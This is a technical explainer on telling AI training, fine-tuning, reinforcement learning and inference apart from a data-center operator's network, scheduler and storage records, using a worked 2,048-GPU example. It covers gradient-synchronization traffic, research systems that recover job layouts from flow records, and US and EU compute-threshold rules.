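# Telling AI training from inference and fine-tuning by network, scheduler and storage records

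## What the operator records, and why the kind of workload matters

Workload classification means working out what kind of job a computer system is running from records of its operation, without reading the job's code or data. AI jobs run on GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in large neural networks, and the main question is whether a customer is training a model or using an existing one. Cloud companies already do some of this classification to tune their services. Governments are interested because the largest training runs tend to produce the most capable models, and the company that owns the machines may be the only party besides the customer in a position to notice such a run.

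Suppose a customer rents 2,048 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs for three months. The data center's operator knows which machines the customer has, how much traffic passes between them, when jobs start and stop, and how much data the customer writes to storage, but not what the program does. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) found in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers typically cannot, by design, retain or inspect a customer's code, data or training settings. The invoice would look the same whether the customer was training a new model, adapting an existing one or running a chatbot.

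So the operator has to rely on signatures, which are patterns in its records that are more common in one kind of workload than in others. A signature is only evidence, since a customer with an unusual setup or something to hide can produce a misleading one.

Suppose this customer is in fact training a dense model with 70 billion parameters, and each training step takes ten seconds. In a dense model, every parameter is used to process every piece of text. We call this invented case the example job.

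### Pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and inference

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights.

Pretraining sets the weights from scratch, usually on trillions of tokens. Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions on a batch of text. In the backward pass, the software calculates a gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to reduce the error. The software then updates the weights. A large run repeats this cycle for weeks or months with very little variation. If several copies of the model share the work, they must exchange gradients in each step so that they all apply the same update before continuing. This exchange is called gradient synchronization. The run also periodically saves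 a checkpoint, a copy of its state from which it can resume after a crash.

Fine-tuning runs the same cycle on a model that already has useful weights, with a smaller and more carefully selected dataset. One minute of it can look exactly like one minute of pretraining. The two differ mostly in how long the job lasts, how many GPUs it occupies and what it loads at the start.

Reinforcement-learning post-training also starts from an existing model, but the model generates its own training material. A program or another model scores these outputs, called rollouts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A single job therefore includes both inference (generating rollouts) and training (adjusting weights). The two often run on separate groups of GPUs, in which case the job must repeatedly copy updated weights from the training group to the generating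 group (weight transfer).

Inference runs a model with fixed weights, so it involves no backward pass or gradients. Serving a request has two phases: prefill, in which the model processes the prompt, and decode, in which it produces the answer token by token. The server keeps intermediate results in a KV cache between tokens so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again. Separate copies of the model can answer separate requests without synchronizing with each other. In a service with human users, the load rises and falls with the time of day.

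Heim and colleagues divide the life of a model a little differently, into design, training, enhancement and deployment. Their "enhancement" stage covers both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That category is too coarse for someone reading network records, because ordinary fine-tuning involves almost no inference, while a reinforcement-learning job can spend most of its time on inference.

### Servers, fabric and the division of a model

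A typical H100 server holds eight GPUs, usually with one network card for each. Inside the server, Nvidia's NVLink connections let each GPU send 450 gigabytes a second to its neighbours. A 400-gigabit network card sends 50 gigabytes a second, a ninth as much. Fast short-range links such as NVLink join GPUs into a scale-up domain, which is normally one server on H100 machines and a rack of 72 GPUs in Nvidia's later NVL72 design. The scale-out fabric is the switched InfiniBand or Ethernet network that connects servers or racks to one another. The operator's switches are in this fabric, so they don't record traffic that stays on NVLink.

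Large models need many GPUs for memory as well as for speed. In a common setup, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for weights, gradients and the optimizer's running averages. For the example job that makes 1.1 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. Engineers have four main ways to divide the work, and most large runs combine several:

- Data parallelism gives each of several complete copies of the model, the replicas, its own share of the batch. At the end of each step the replicas synchronize gradients. They do this with a collective communication, an operation in which a whole group of processors exchanges data together. The classic one is all-reduce: every member contributes its numbers and every member gets back the sum.
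- Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic within each layer. The GPUs have to combine partial results several times per layer, which is why engineers try hard to keep them within one scale-up domain.
- Pipeline parallelism places successive groups of layers on different GPUs. Each stage passes its results on to the next, and gradients come back the other way, in many short transfers per step.
- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which only a few of many subnetworks ("experts") process any given token. The experts sit on different GPUs and tokens travel out to them and back, in an exchange known as all-to-all.

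The example job uses tensor parallelism of 8, pipeline parallelism of 4 and data parallelism of 64. Each replica therefore uses 8 × 4 = 32 GPUs, or four servers, and the 64 replicas use 2,048 GPUs in total. Tensor-parallel traffic stays inside the servers. Pipeline transfers and gradient synchronization cross the fabric, where the operator can measure them.

Inference servers also use tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism, so heavy traffic among GPUs doesn't prove that a workload is training. Only training needs its replicas to apply the same update, so gradient synchronization is the most useful sign to look for.

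An engineer can calculate how much network traffic a given model should cause. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this in stages, from raw text through the model's internal arrays to the network. The size of an array follows from the model and the batch, but the bytes that cross a particular link also depend on the parallelism, the algorithm behind each collective operation and the layout of the network. An analyst who works back from the bytes to the model therefore has to make assumptions about all of these. The paper notes that technical reports on leading models often leave out the parallelism, the placement of the GPUs and the network topology, so published descriptions are of limited help.

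### Network, scheduler and storage records

The operator's records come from three systems and differ greatly in time resolution. The resolutions given here are typical settings, which an operator can usually change.

| Record | What it contains | Typical time resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Network: port counters | Total bytes and packets in and out of each port | 30 seconds to 5 minutes with older polling; seconds or less with streaming telemetry |
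| Network: flow records | Source, destination, bytes, start and end of each flow | 1 to 30 minutes for flows that stay open |
| Network: packet mirroring | Copies of individual packets, or of their headers | Microseconds or better |
| Scheduler | Size of request, submission, start, end, failures and restarts | About 1 second |
| Storage | Bytes read and written, by which machine and when | Per request in access logs; often 1 minute in summary metrics |

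Port counters take few resources to collect and cover the whole fabric, but unlike flow records, they do not identify the two endpoints of a connection. A switch or network card writes a flow record when a flow ends or a timer runs out. Because a training job's connections can stay open for weeks, in practice the timer determines the time resolution. Many switches also examine only one in every few hundred or few thousand packets and estimate the totals from that sample. In GPU clusters, the network card usually reads GPU memory directly and bypasses the server's operating system, so flow logs from ordinary host software miss the traffic that matters most.

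Packet mirroring gives the most detail but uses the most network capacity. With ERSPAN (Encapsulated Remote Switched Port Analyzer), a switch copies packets and wraps each copy in an outer packet that can cross the network to an analysis machine. Fully copying the traffic on a busy 400-gigabit port takes another 400 gigabits of capacity, so operators mirror a few ports for a short time or cut each copy down to its header. Headers are enough for timing and addresses, and keeping only them avoids collecting the customer's data. ERSPAN and the usual flow-record formats are designed for Ethernet and internet-protocol networks. On InfiniBand, the operator depends more on port counters and the vendor's own tools.

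A scheduler is the program that assigns machines to jobs. Its log can reveal gang scheduling, the practice of starting all the processes of a job together or none of them. The log records times to the second, which is precise enough for jobs that run for hours. It is less useful for long reservations, because a customer who takes whole machines for months can run a private scheduler on them, leaving a single entry in the operator's log. Billing data is also less detailed for reserved machines. According to Heim and colleagues, providers bill them in units from days to months, and bill on-demand machines in units from seconds to hours.

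Storage records have a similar gap, because a customer can write to the disks inside the rented servers, which the operator's storage service does not log. When data goes to shared storage, minute-level figures are often enough to identify large checkpoints.

Operators keep most of these records whether or not anyone wants to classify workloads. Heim and colleagues drew on public privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They concluded that providers already collect billing data and cluster-level data such as power draw and bandwidth between machines, and that some also collect measurements from within the server, such as how busy each GPU is. They rated billing data as very hard for a customer to falsify. A customer can reshape network traffic and GPU activity, though doing so would probably reduce performance.

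### What averaging destroys

A 400-gigabit port that sends at full speed for 100 milliseconds of every second and is idle for the other 900 averages 40 gigabits a second. If the operator reads the port's counter every 15 seconds, each reading gives that same average, as it would for a port sending a steady 40 gigabits a second. The readings therefore don't show the bursts, which might have pointed to training.

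Pipeline transfers are shorter still. If the example job works on sequences of 8,192 tokens and represents each token inside the model by 8,192 two-byte numbers, each transfer from one stage to the next carries 134 megabytes and takes 2.7 milliseconds on a 400-gigabit link. Averaged over 15 seconds, one such transfer uses less than 0.02% of the port's capacity.

Averaging can distort slower cycles instead of removing them, which is arguably worse. The example job synchronizes gradients every ten seconds, so 15-second readings alternately cover two bursts and one. The resulting graph shows a regular 30-second cycle that does not exist in the job. With one-minute readings, each interval covers six bursts and the line is flat again. To recover the real cycle, the operator has to read the counter more than twice per cycle, here at intervals shorter than five seconds. Measuring how long each burst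 lasts requires intervals much shorter than the burst.

Records averaged over 15 seconds or even five minutes can't be used to measure the step time, but they preserve totals, so they still show when a job started, whether all 2,048 ports carry similar loads, and whether the load follows users' waking hours.

### The proposal to make operators classify

Heim and colleagues (March 2024) make the fullest case for giving operators this job. They propose that compute providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments, roughly as banks do in controlling money laundering. Providers would secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify what large customers are doing and in some cases cut off those who break the rules.

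In their suggested classification procedure, the provider first lists the configurations it offers that are large enough to train a leading model efficiently. It collects records from known workloads on those configurations and uses them to set thresholds or train a classifier. It then asks each customer using that much hardware to declare what the machines are for, checks the declaration against the records, and investigates further if the two don't match or the classifier's result is uncertain. The declaration helps because testing a specific claim, such as "this is an inference service", is much easier than identifying an unknown workload without one.

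They thought classification was likely feasible for large-scale pretraining and large-scale inference. Their rating does not mention fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the harder cases. They acknowledged that published classifiers' error rates may be too high for reports to a regulator, that customers with enough at stake will disguise their work, and that a scheme in one country may push customers to another. They also thought anything more specific, such as which data went into a model, could not be determined without access to the customer's code or data.

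Heim and colleagues' case study was US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It set a reporting threshold for training runs of more than 10^26 operations. A chatbot service could perform as many operations over its lifetime without having to report them, so an operator that knew only the total could not tell whether the threshold applied. Heim and colleagues estimated that reaching it would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed. That figure looks too high, because an H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 34% of that peak, about 38,000 would be enough. The example job, at the same utilization, would perform 5.4 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, about 5% of the threshold.

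President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule of that month used the same threshold. According to the law firm King & Spalding, it required a license worldwide for the weights of closed models trained on more than 10^26 operations. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) noted that cloud providers should in some cases ask whether a customer meant to export the model. The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

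### The rules in force in late 2026

The US rule that replaced it does not depend on whether the workload is training or inference. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center when the supplier knows that the data center will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that, before the rule took effect, US export controls did not stop data centers from renting computing power to these companies remotely.

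Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, summed over a data center or a set of linked ones. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. The example job, with 2,048 GPUs, is well over it and would be just as far over if the GPUs were running a chatbot, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's stated concern is computing power for "training or running" advanced models. The operator has to establish who owns the customer and how much hardware the customer can use. The kind of workload matters only for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, which are exempt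 from the license requirement whether they are training or serving.

Conditions on sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China also concern the identity of users. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, they include a description of the buyer's customer checks and a list of intended remote users in certain countries.

In the European Union the distinction does matter. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that Article 51 of the AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the old American figure. The provider must then notify the European Commission, possibly before training has finished. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the provider has two weeks to do so and must include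 its compute estimate and the method behind it. The Act as a whole reaches full effect only in 2028, but the Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

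Fine-tuning has its own threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If another company took over the example job's model after its 90 days of training, it could fine-tune it on the same 2,048 GPUs, at the same utilization, for 30 days before crossing that threshold.

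These duties fall on the model's developer. The Act's compute thresholds do not require a data-center operator to classify anything, so the operator's records are mainly useful for checking what the developer reports. They suit that purpose fairly well because the European Commission's guidelines (2025) include a hardware-based method for estimating training compute, and the operator knows which hardware the customer had and for how long.

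The legal categories do not exactly match the technical ones. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that training compute includes pretraining, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. A model that writes training text for its successor is doing inference, and the network records will look like inference, but the compute can still count as training toward the 10^25 threshold.

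## Recognizing gradient synchronization in network traffic

In the example job, gradient synchronization takes less than 2% of each ten-second step. For the rest of the step, the network is idle or busy with other transfers, some of which an inference service would also produce. To find the synchronization, an analyst needs to know which other transfers a training step includes and in what order they occur.

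### One training step in time order

Suppose each replica in the example job processes 32 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, and the model has 80 layers, with 20 in each pipeline stage. These figures are consistent with the utilization of about 34% assumed earlier.

The step begins with forward passes. The software feeds the sequences into the pipeline one at a time, as micro-batches. The first stage processes a sequence, sends the results (called activations) to the second stage and starts on the next sequence. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, count four tensor-parallel all-reduces per layer for each micro-batch, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The number rises to six if the software saves memory by recomputing activations during the backward pass.

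Once the pipeline is full, each stage alternates between a forward pass on one micro-batch and a backward pass on an earlier one. In simulations reported in *HyGra* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the bandwidth of pipeline traffic rose gradually as the pipeline filled, stayed level while all stages were busy and fell to zero as the last micro-batches finished. The cycle then repeated.

Gradient synchronization comes last, after each GPU has added up its gradients over all 32 micro-batches. The GPU then exchanges them with its 63 counterparts, which hold the same part of the model in the other replicas. The backward pass runs from the model's last layers to its first, so the last pipeline stage finishes earliest and starts synchronizing while the others are still computing. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) profiled a step of a 7-billion-parameter model on an idealized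 400-gigabit network. Plotted over time, demand from pipeline transfers was rectangular, while demand from gradient synchronization looked like a staircase because the exchanges of different stages partly overlapped.

In the example job, one micro-batch's backward pass through one stage takes roughly 0.19 seconds, and a synchronization takes 0.17 seconds at full speed. Each port therefore carries one burst per step, while the whole fabric carries four in quick succession over about 0.7 seconds.

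The table shows what one GPU in a middle pipeline stage of the example job sends in each step, without recomputation.

| Parallelism | Partners | Operations per step | Size of each | Total sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 7 GPUs in the same server | 2,560 all-reduces | 134 MB | 601 GB |
| Pipeline | 1 GPU in each neighbouring stage | 64 transfers | 134 MB | 8.6 GB |
| Data | 63 counterparts in other replicas | 1 all-reduce | 4.4 GB | 8.6 GB |

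The operator's switches record only the pipeline and data-parallel traffic. The two totals happen to be equal here, and an hourly byte count could not separate them. Their timing is very different, though. Pipeline traffic consists of 64 transfers of 2.7 milliseconds each, scattered over the whole step, and gradient traffic is one burst more than 60 times as long. (Some software splits each activation among the eight tensor-parallel GPUs, in which case each network card sends only an eighth of the pipeline traffic in the table.)

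Pipeline transfers and gradient bursts also respond differently to changes in the job. Avesani and colleagues calculate the size of an activation as the number of sequences × the tokens per sequence × the width of the model × the bytes per number, and the size of the gradients as the number of parameters × the bytes per number. If the customer doubles the sequence length, each pipeline transfer doubles in size and the gradient burst stays the same.

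### The volume of a gradient synchronization

The standard way to carry out an all-reduce is to arrange the *d* participating GPUs in a ring. Each GPU divides its gradients into *d* chunks. In the first round, every GPU sends one chunk to its neighbour, which adds it to its own version of that chunk and passes the sum on in the next round. After *d* − 1 rounds, each GPU holds the complete sum for one chunk. This first half is an operation in its own right, called reduce-scatter. In the second half, an all-gather, the GPUs pass the finished chunks around the ring for another *d* − 1 rounds until every GPU has all of them.

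Each GPU has then sent 2(*d* − 1) chunks, each containing 1/*d* of the gradients. For a model with *N* parameters, the volume that each GPU sends is:

*N* × bytes per parameter × 2(*d* − 1)/*d*

This version assumes that every GPU holds a complete copy of the model. If tensor parallelism of *t* and pipeline parallelism of *p* divide the model, each GPU has gradients only for its own share, and the volume becomes:

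*N*/(*p* × *t*) × bytes per parameter × 2(*d* − 1)/*d*

The example job splits 70 billion parameters over 4 × 8 = 32 GPUs, or 2.19 billion per GPU. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, the gradients for those parameters occupy 4.4 GB. With 64 replicas, the last factor is 2 × 63/64 = 1.97, so each GPU sends and receives about 8.6 GB each way per step. This takes 0.17 seconds over a 400-gigabit link.

The last factor is 1 for two replicas and approaches 2 as their number grows. Going from 64 replicas to 128 would add less than 1% to the burst, so its size depends almost entirely on how much of the model each GPU holds. Burst size is therefore useful for estimating the size of the model, but much less so for estimating the number of replicas.

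Two common choices each change the burst size by about a factor of two. Many teams add up gradients in 32-bit numbers for accuracy, which would increase the example job's burst to 17.2 GB. Some switches can do the summing themselves, as with Nvidia's SHARP technology. Each GPU then sends its gradients only once and gets the sum back, which would reduce the burst to 4.4 GB.

Memory-saving methods also change how replicas exchange data. Plain data parallelism wastes memory because every replica stores the same weights and optimizer state (the running averages that the update rule needs). Zero Redundancy Optimizer (ZeRO) and Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP) give each replica only a slice of this data, called a shard.

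Sharding only the optimizer state has little effect on traffic volume. After the reduce-scatter, each GPU has the complete gradients for one slice of the parameters. It updates those weights, and an all-gather then distributes the new weights instead of the summed gradients. If the weights are sharded too, each GPU must gather a layer's weights shortly before using them, normally once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the volume of one all-gather or one reduce-scatter as (*d* − 1)/*d* of the data, half that of an all-reduce. Full sharding needs two all-gathers and one reduce-scatter, so it sends 50% more data than plain data parallelism.

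| What the replicas shard | Exchanges | Sent per GPU, as a multiple of its 4.4 GB share | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All-reduce of gradients | 2(*d* − 1)/*d* | 8.6 GB |
| Optimizer state, with or without gradients (ZeRO stages 1 and 2) | Reduce-scatter of gradients, all-gather of weights | 2(*d* − 1)/*d* | 8.6 GB |
| Weights as well (ZeRO stage 3, FSDP) | Two all-gathers of weights, reduce-scatter of gradients | 3(*d* − 1)/*d* | 12.9 GB |

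The last row assumes one forward and backward pass per step. With 32 micro-batches, the software would normally have to gather the weights again for each one, so engineers rarely combine full sharding with a long pipeline.

A more realistic use of FSDP would shard the 70-billion-parameter model over all 2,048 GPUs, with no tensor or pipeline parallelism. Each GPU would then process one sequence per step and send 420 GB. If the ring passes through all eight GPUs of a server before it leaves, seven-eighths of this traffic stays on NVLink, and each network card sends about 52 GB in 240 pulses of 4.4 milliseconds each, three for each layer. An analyst looking for one long burst at the end of the step would not find it, even though the job is the same size and trains the same model.

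### Predicted and measured traffic

Engineers can calculate most of this traffic before a job starts. Li and colleagues trained a 39-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs with two layouts and recorded a traffic matrix for each, showing how many bytes every GPU sent to every other. Most of the matrix was empty because each GPU sent data to only a few others. The layout determined which GPUs exchanged data, and the model's dimensions determined how much. Across eight models of 1.5 to 145 billion parameters, their formulas predicted computation and communication times with about 95% accuracy.

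The timing was regular too. A GPU training the 145-billion-parameter model alternated between transmitting ("on") and computing ("off"). Each micro-batch produced two nearly identical blocks of traffic, one for the forward pass and one for the backward pass, and each block contained several tensor-parallel exchanges and one pipeline transfer. The pattern would look sparser on the operator's switches, because tensor-parallel traffic usually doesn't reach them.

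Tensor parallelism accounted for more than 99% of all bytes in these experiments, and pipeline and data-parallel communication took about 1% of the step. Most of the tests had two replicas, however, and the largest model had only one, so it had no gradient synchronization. Li and colleagues argue that the result holds at larger scales because GPU memory limits the synchronization volume. That is broadly right, but their two-replica jobs sent half as much gradient data per GPU as a job with many replicas would. Dividing the same batch among more replicas also means that each one processes fewer micro-batches and sends less tensor-parallel traffic, but no less gradient data. Tensor parallelism makes up about 97% of the bytes in the example job, according to the formulas.

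Communication can also take far more of the step than the example job suggests. Li and colleagues report data from a partner company on five unnamed production models, which ran on 384 to 1,664 GPUs and spent up to 20%, 27%, 53%, 43% and 55% of the step on communication. In *MCCL*, Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026) simulated one pipeline stage of Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and found that communication took about 34% of the step. Nearly all of that was tensor-parallel traffic, and the exchanges between replicas took only 0.7%. Each tensor-parallel group had 16 GPUs but each server had only eight, so part of the tensor-parallel traffic would cross the fabric and could hide the much smaller gradient traffic.

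In *NIXT*, Jia, Das and colleagues (2026) measured a real pretraining job for Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 2,048 H100s. Reduce-scatter accounted for 58.5% of the recorded bytes, all-gather for 41.2%, and all-reduce and broadcast together for less than 0.4%. Searching these records for all-reduce operations would have turned up very little, because the software performed the two halves of all-reduce, reduce-scatter and all-gather, separately. The groups that did most of the synchronizing each had 32 GPUs in 32 different servers, as expected for a job with tensor and pipeline parallelism of 8 each. Their messages were mostly between 13 and 27 MB, in a few fixed sizes that recurred throughout the run. Training software typically divides gradients into buckets, so a burst contains many messages of the same size.

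Jia and colleagues found that 70.4% of bytes took paths between servers. This figure isn't comparable with the one from Li and colleagues, although the two seem to contradict each other. The tool behind the Nemotron measurements samples operations of Nvidia's communication library instead of recording all of them, so its percentages are a rough guide to what the software sent. They still support the view that gradient and weight exchanges can be a large part of the traffic the operator can measure.

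Pipeline transfers can also dominate communication. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) profiled training runs of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 benchmark model on 256 and 512 H100s. Pipeline transfers took about 90% of communication time and gradient all-reduces about 4%. These runs used 16 pipeline stages and gave each GPU six separate groups of layers instead of one. That arrangement shortens idle periods but multiplies the number of transfers, so the gradient burst is harder to pick out by volume alone.

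These jobs all produce repetitive traffic. In *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding*, Long, Gao and colleagues (2026) analyzed a recording of an 18-billion-parameter model training on 256 A100 GPUs. Flows competed for the same links 65,870 times, but in only 1,488 distinct patterns. Algorithms that recover jobs from flow records depend on this regularity.

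### Mixture-of-experts training

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small neural network called the router selects experts for each token while the job is running, so the exact traffic cannot be calculated in advance. Each expert layer needs two all-to-all exchanges in the forward pass, one to send tokens to the experts and one to return the results, and two more in the backward pass.

Li and colleagues measured these four all-to-all exchanges in a model with 1.3 billion parameters and found that the first determines the rest. In the second, GPU B returns to GPU A the same amount of data that A sent it in the first. The backward pass repeats both exchanges because the gradients have to go to the same experts as the tokens did. Inference includes the first two exchanges but not the last two, so all-to-all traffic by itself is not a sign of training.

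The traffic also became more even over the first 500 steps, since training discourages the router from overloading a few experts. Its average volume rose, but this was specific to the model, whose router could send each token to either one or two experts and increasingly used two. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) also describes routing as unstable early in training. In *MoX* (2026), recorded traffic from two much larger models, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Qwen 3, was well balanced. The first few hundred steps may therefore be a poor basis for judging a mixture-of-experts job.

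Mixture-of-experts models synchronize the gradients for shared weights and for experts across different groups of GPUs, because every replica has the same attention layers but each expert exists on only some of the GPUs. When Ferrero and colleagues simulated one pipeline stage of DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 GPUs, the gradients for the shared weights were synchronized across all 1,024, and those for each set of experts across a group of 16. The two kinds of synchronization together took about 13% of training time, compared with less than 1% in the Llama simulation.

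Communication took about 65% of the time. Reduce-scatters within the 64-GPU expert groups accounted for 44.5 percentage points of this, and all-to-all exchanges for less than 8. This is one simulated layout, and other software may divide the work differently, but it shows that the heaviest traffic in a mixture-of-experts job isn't necessarily all-to-all.

### What blurs the pattern

Software tries to overlap communication with computation. It can send the gradients of the last layers while the GPU is still calculating those of earlier layers, which makes a burst lower and longer. In the GPT-3 runs of Konishi and colleagues, computation was under way during 72% of communication time on 256 GPUs and 67% on 512. Overlap doesn't change the number of bytes sent, so adding up the traffic over a whole step is safer than looking for peaks at full speed. In the example job, overlap would make little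 difference because gradients are ready to send only during the last backward pass, which lasts about as long as the burst. In the FSDP version of the job, the traffic would spread over the entire step.

Congestion can lengthen the interval between bursts. Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X*, trained a reduced version of DeepSeek-V3 on 16 servers and then added unrelated traffic to the network. The average step rose from 735 milliseconds to 1.18 seconds on standard Ethernet but stayed at about 668 milliseconds on Nvidia's Spectrum-X network. In the operator's records, a congested job would show bursts of the same total size at longer and less regular intervals. All its ports should slow down together, because no replica can start the next step until the synchronization is complete.

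One slow machine has a similar effect on the whole job but affects individual ports differently. Khashab and colleagues found that the healthy ports alternate between full speed and idleness while they wait for the slow port, whose speed fluctuates. A histogram of port speeds over very short intervals therefore has two peaks for the healthy machines, which also helps the operator find the faulty one.

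Some variation in bandwidth is normal. Jia and colleagues compared the bandwidth of the same all-gather in the Nemotron job and in an isolated test on the same cluster. The average was nearly the same, but the relative variation between servers was more than twice as large in real training. The all-gather also took around 70 seconds to reach a stable speed, so the first minute or two of a recording can be misleading.

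Coarse sampling hides the bursts but still lets analysts compare ports. In Konishi and colleagues' 60-second readings from one job on 64 servers, all eight ports of the busiest server peaked at about 22.6 GB a second, counting both directions, out of a nominal 100. In another job, six ports reached about 18.9 GB a second and two reached only 8. Equal loads across ports are typical of training, but an uneven reading doesn't rule it out.

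Khashab and colleagues use sampling intervals between 100 microseconds and 10 milliseconds to diagnose problems. Sampling every 10 milliseconds would give about 17 readings for each gradient burst in the example job, enough to measure its length and shape. One-second readings would still be enough to measure the time between bursts and the volume of each one. The pipeline transfers average 0.9 GB a second, so a reading that contains the whole burst would be about ten times as high.

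Newer networks also divide a single connection among several paths. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) describes a 50,000-GPU pretraining job at OpenAI in which each network card had four 200-gigabit ports and spread the packets of every connection over all of them. On such a network, each port would carry about 2.2 GB of the example job's 8.6 GB burst. An analyst who measured only one port would underestimate the synchronization volume by a factor of four, so analysts have to add up the counters of all ports on a card.

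## Recovering jobs and their layout from flow records

A data center runs many jobs at once, so an analyst looking for gradient synchronization first needs to know which GPUs are working together. The scheduler's log often records this, but not when a customer runs a private scheduler on reserved servers.

Two Chinese cloud companies have built systems that recover job structure from network traffic, in order to find faults and slow machines without looking at customers' code. Huawei Cloud's LLMPrism (2025) uses flow records to work out which GPUs form a job, what each connection is for and when each training step begins and ends. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Alibaba Cloud that uses less detailed data, the throughput of each network card, but starts with a list of the machines in each job.

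### Finding jobs among thousands of GPUs

LLMPrism uses switch traffic records, which give the sender, receiver, time and size of each flow. It first links any two GPUs that exchange a flow, then puts all GPUs connected directly or through other GPUs into one group.

In the example job, this step would produce eight groups instead of one. Suppose we number the GPUs in each server from 1 to 8. GPU 1 exchanges pipeline transfers with GPU 1 in the servers that hold the neighbouring stages, and gradients with GPU 1 in the matching servers of other replicas. It never has to send anything across the fabric to a GPU with a different number. All the number 1 GPUs therefore form one group of 256, the number 2 GPUs form another, and so on. Only tensor-parallel traffic, which stays on NVLink, connects these groups.

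The next step merges groups that share servers. The eight groups in the example job all occupy the same 256 servers, so they become one job of 2,048 GPUs. In a test on 2,880 GPUs, LLMPrism found 19 jobs from one minute of flow records. A minute is usually long enough because each step of a job uses the same connections, and a minute would cover several steps of the example job. But if a job's replicas exchanged nothing during that minute, they would look like separate jobs.

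Merging by server can also combine unrelated jobs that share a server. On Alibaba's platform, customers run their programs in containers, which are isolated software environments. Liu and colleagues report that about 83% of these containers have eight network cards and about 9% have four. A container with four cards might share a server with another customer's container. The operator can avoid merging their jobs by separating the traffic by customer first, but that doesn't help if both jobs belong to the same customer.

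### Labeling the connections

Once LLMPrism has found a job, it divides the flows between each pair of GPUs into training steps. It does this with change-point detection, methods for finding points where the statistical behaviour of a series changes. Here the change is from closely spaced transfers within a step to the longer gap before the next step.

LLMPrism then counts the distinct flow sizes between each pair of GPUs within a step. In the example job, every pipeline transfer is 134 MB because every micro-batch contains the same number of tokens. Gradients usually travel in buckets whose sizes depend on the layers they cover, so a data-parallel pair exchanges flows of several sizes. It therefore labels a pair with one flow size as pipeline parallel and a pair with several as data parallel.

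This requires records of individual transfers. A flow record that totals a connection's traffic over a minute is good enough for finding groups, but doesn't give the size of each transfer. Sampled records give only a rough estimate of that size. If a switch examines one packet in 4,096 and each packet carries about 4 kilobytes, it will examine only about eight packets from each pipeline transfer. The connection would be easy to find, but two transfers of the same size could well appear to differ by a third or more.

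The labels also depend on how customers set up their software. If a team trains on sequences of varying length without padding them, its pipeline transfers will vary in size and look like data-parallel traffic. If its gradient buckets are all the same size, data-parallel connections will look like pipeline connections. A correction step can catch some of these errors by comparing labels across pairs of GPUs. For example, if GPUs A and B hold the same part of the model, and so do B and C, then A and C must too, so the connection between them can't be a pipeline one.

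In five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, LLMPrism labeled 96% of pairs correctly without the correction step and 100% with it. Five jobs on one company's platform are a small sample, though, and they may have used similar software.

An analyst can use the labels to reconstruct a timeline. Data-parallel traffic marks the end of each step, and the gaps between transfers show when the GPUs were computing or waiting. LLMPrism's timelines were accurate to within 0.3%, or 30 milliseconds for a ten-second step.

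### Inferring the layout from throughput alone

SkeletonHunter finds network faults by sending small test messages between network cards and looking for delays and losses. Testing every pair of cards in a large job takes too long (about 34 minutes for one round with 2,048 cards), so Liu and colleagues wanted to test only the pairs that training uses.

Few pairs of cards exchange traffic over the network. In a 512-GPU job with tensor, pipeline and data parallelism of 8 each, a card in a middle pipeline stage has only nine partners: seven counterparts in the other replicas and one in each neighbouring stage. Alibaba doesn't know its customers' parallelism settings, and for privacy, security and stability reasons it didn't want to modify the networking software inside their containers to record individual connections. SkeletonHunter therefore infers the layout from each card's throughput, measured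 once a second.

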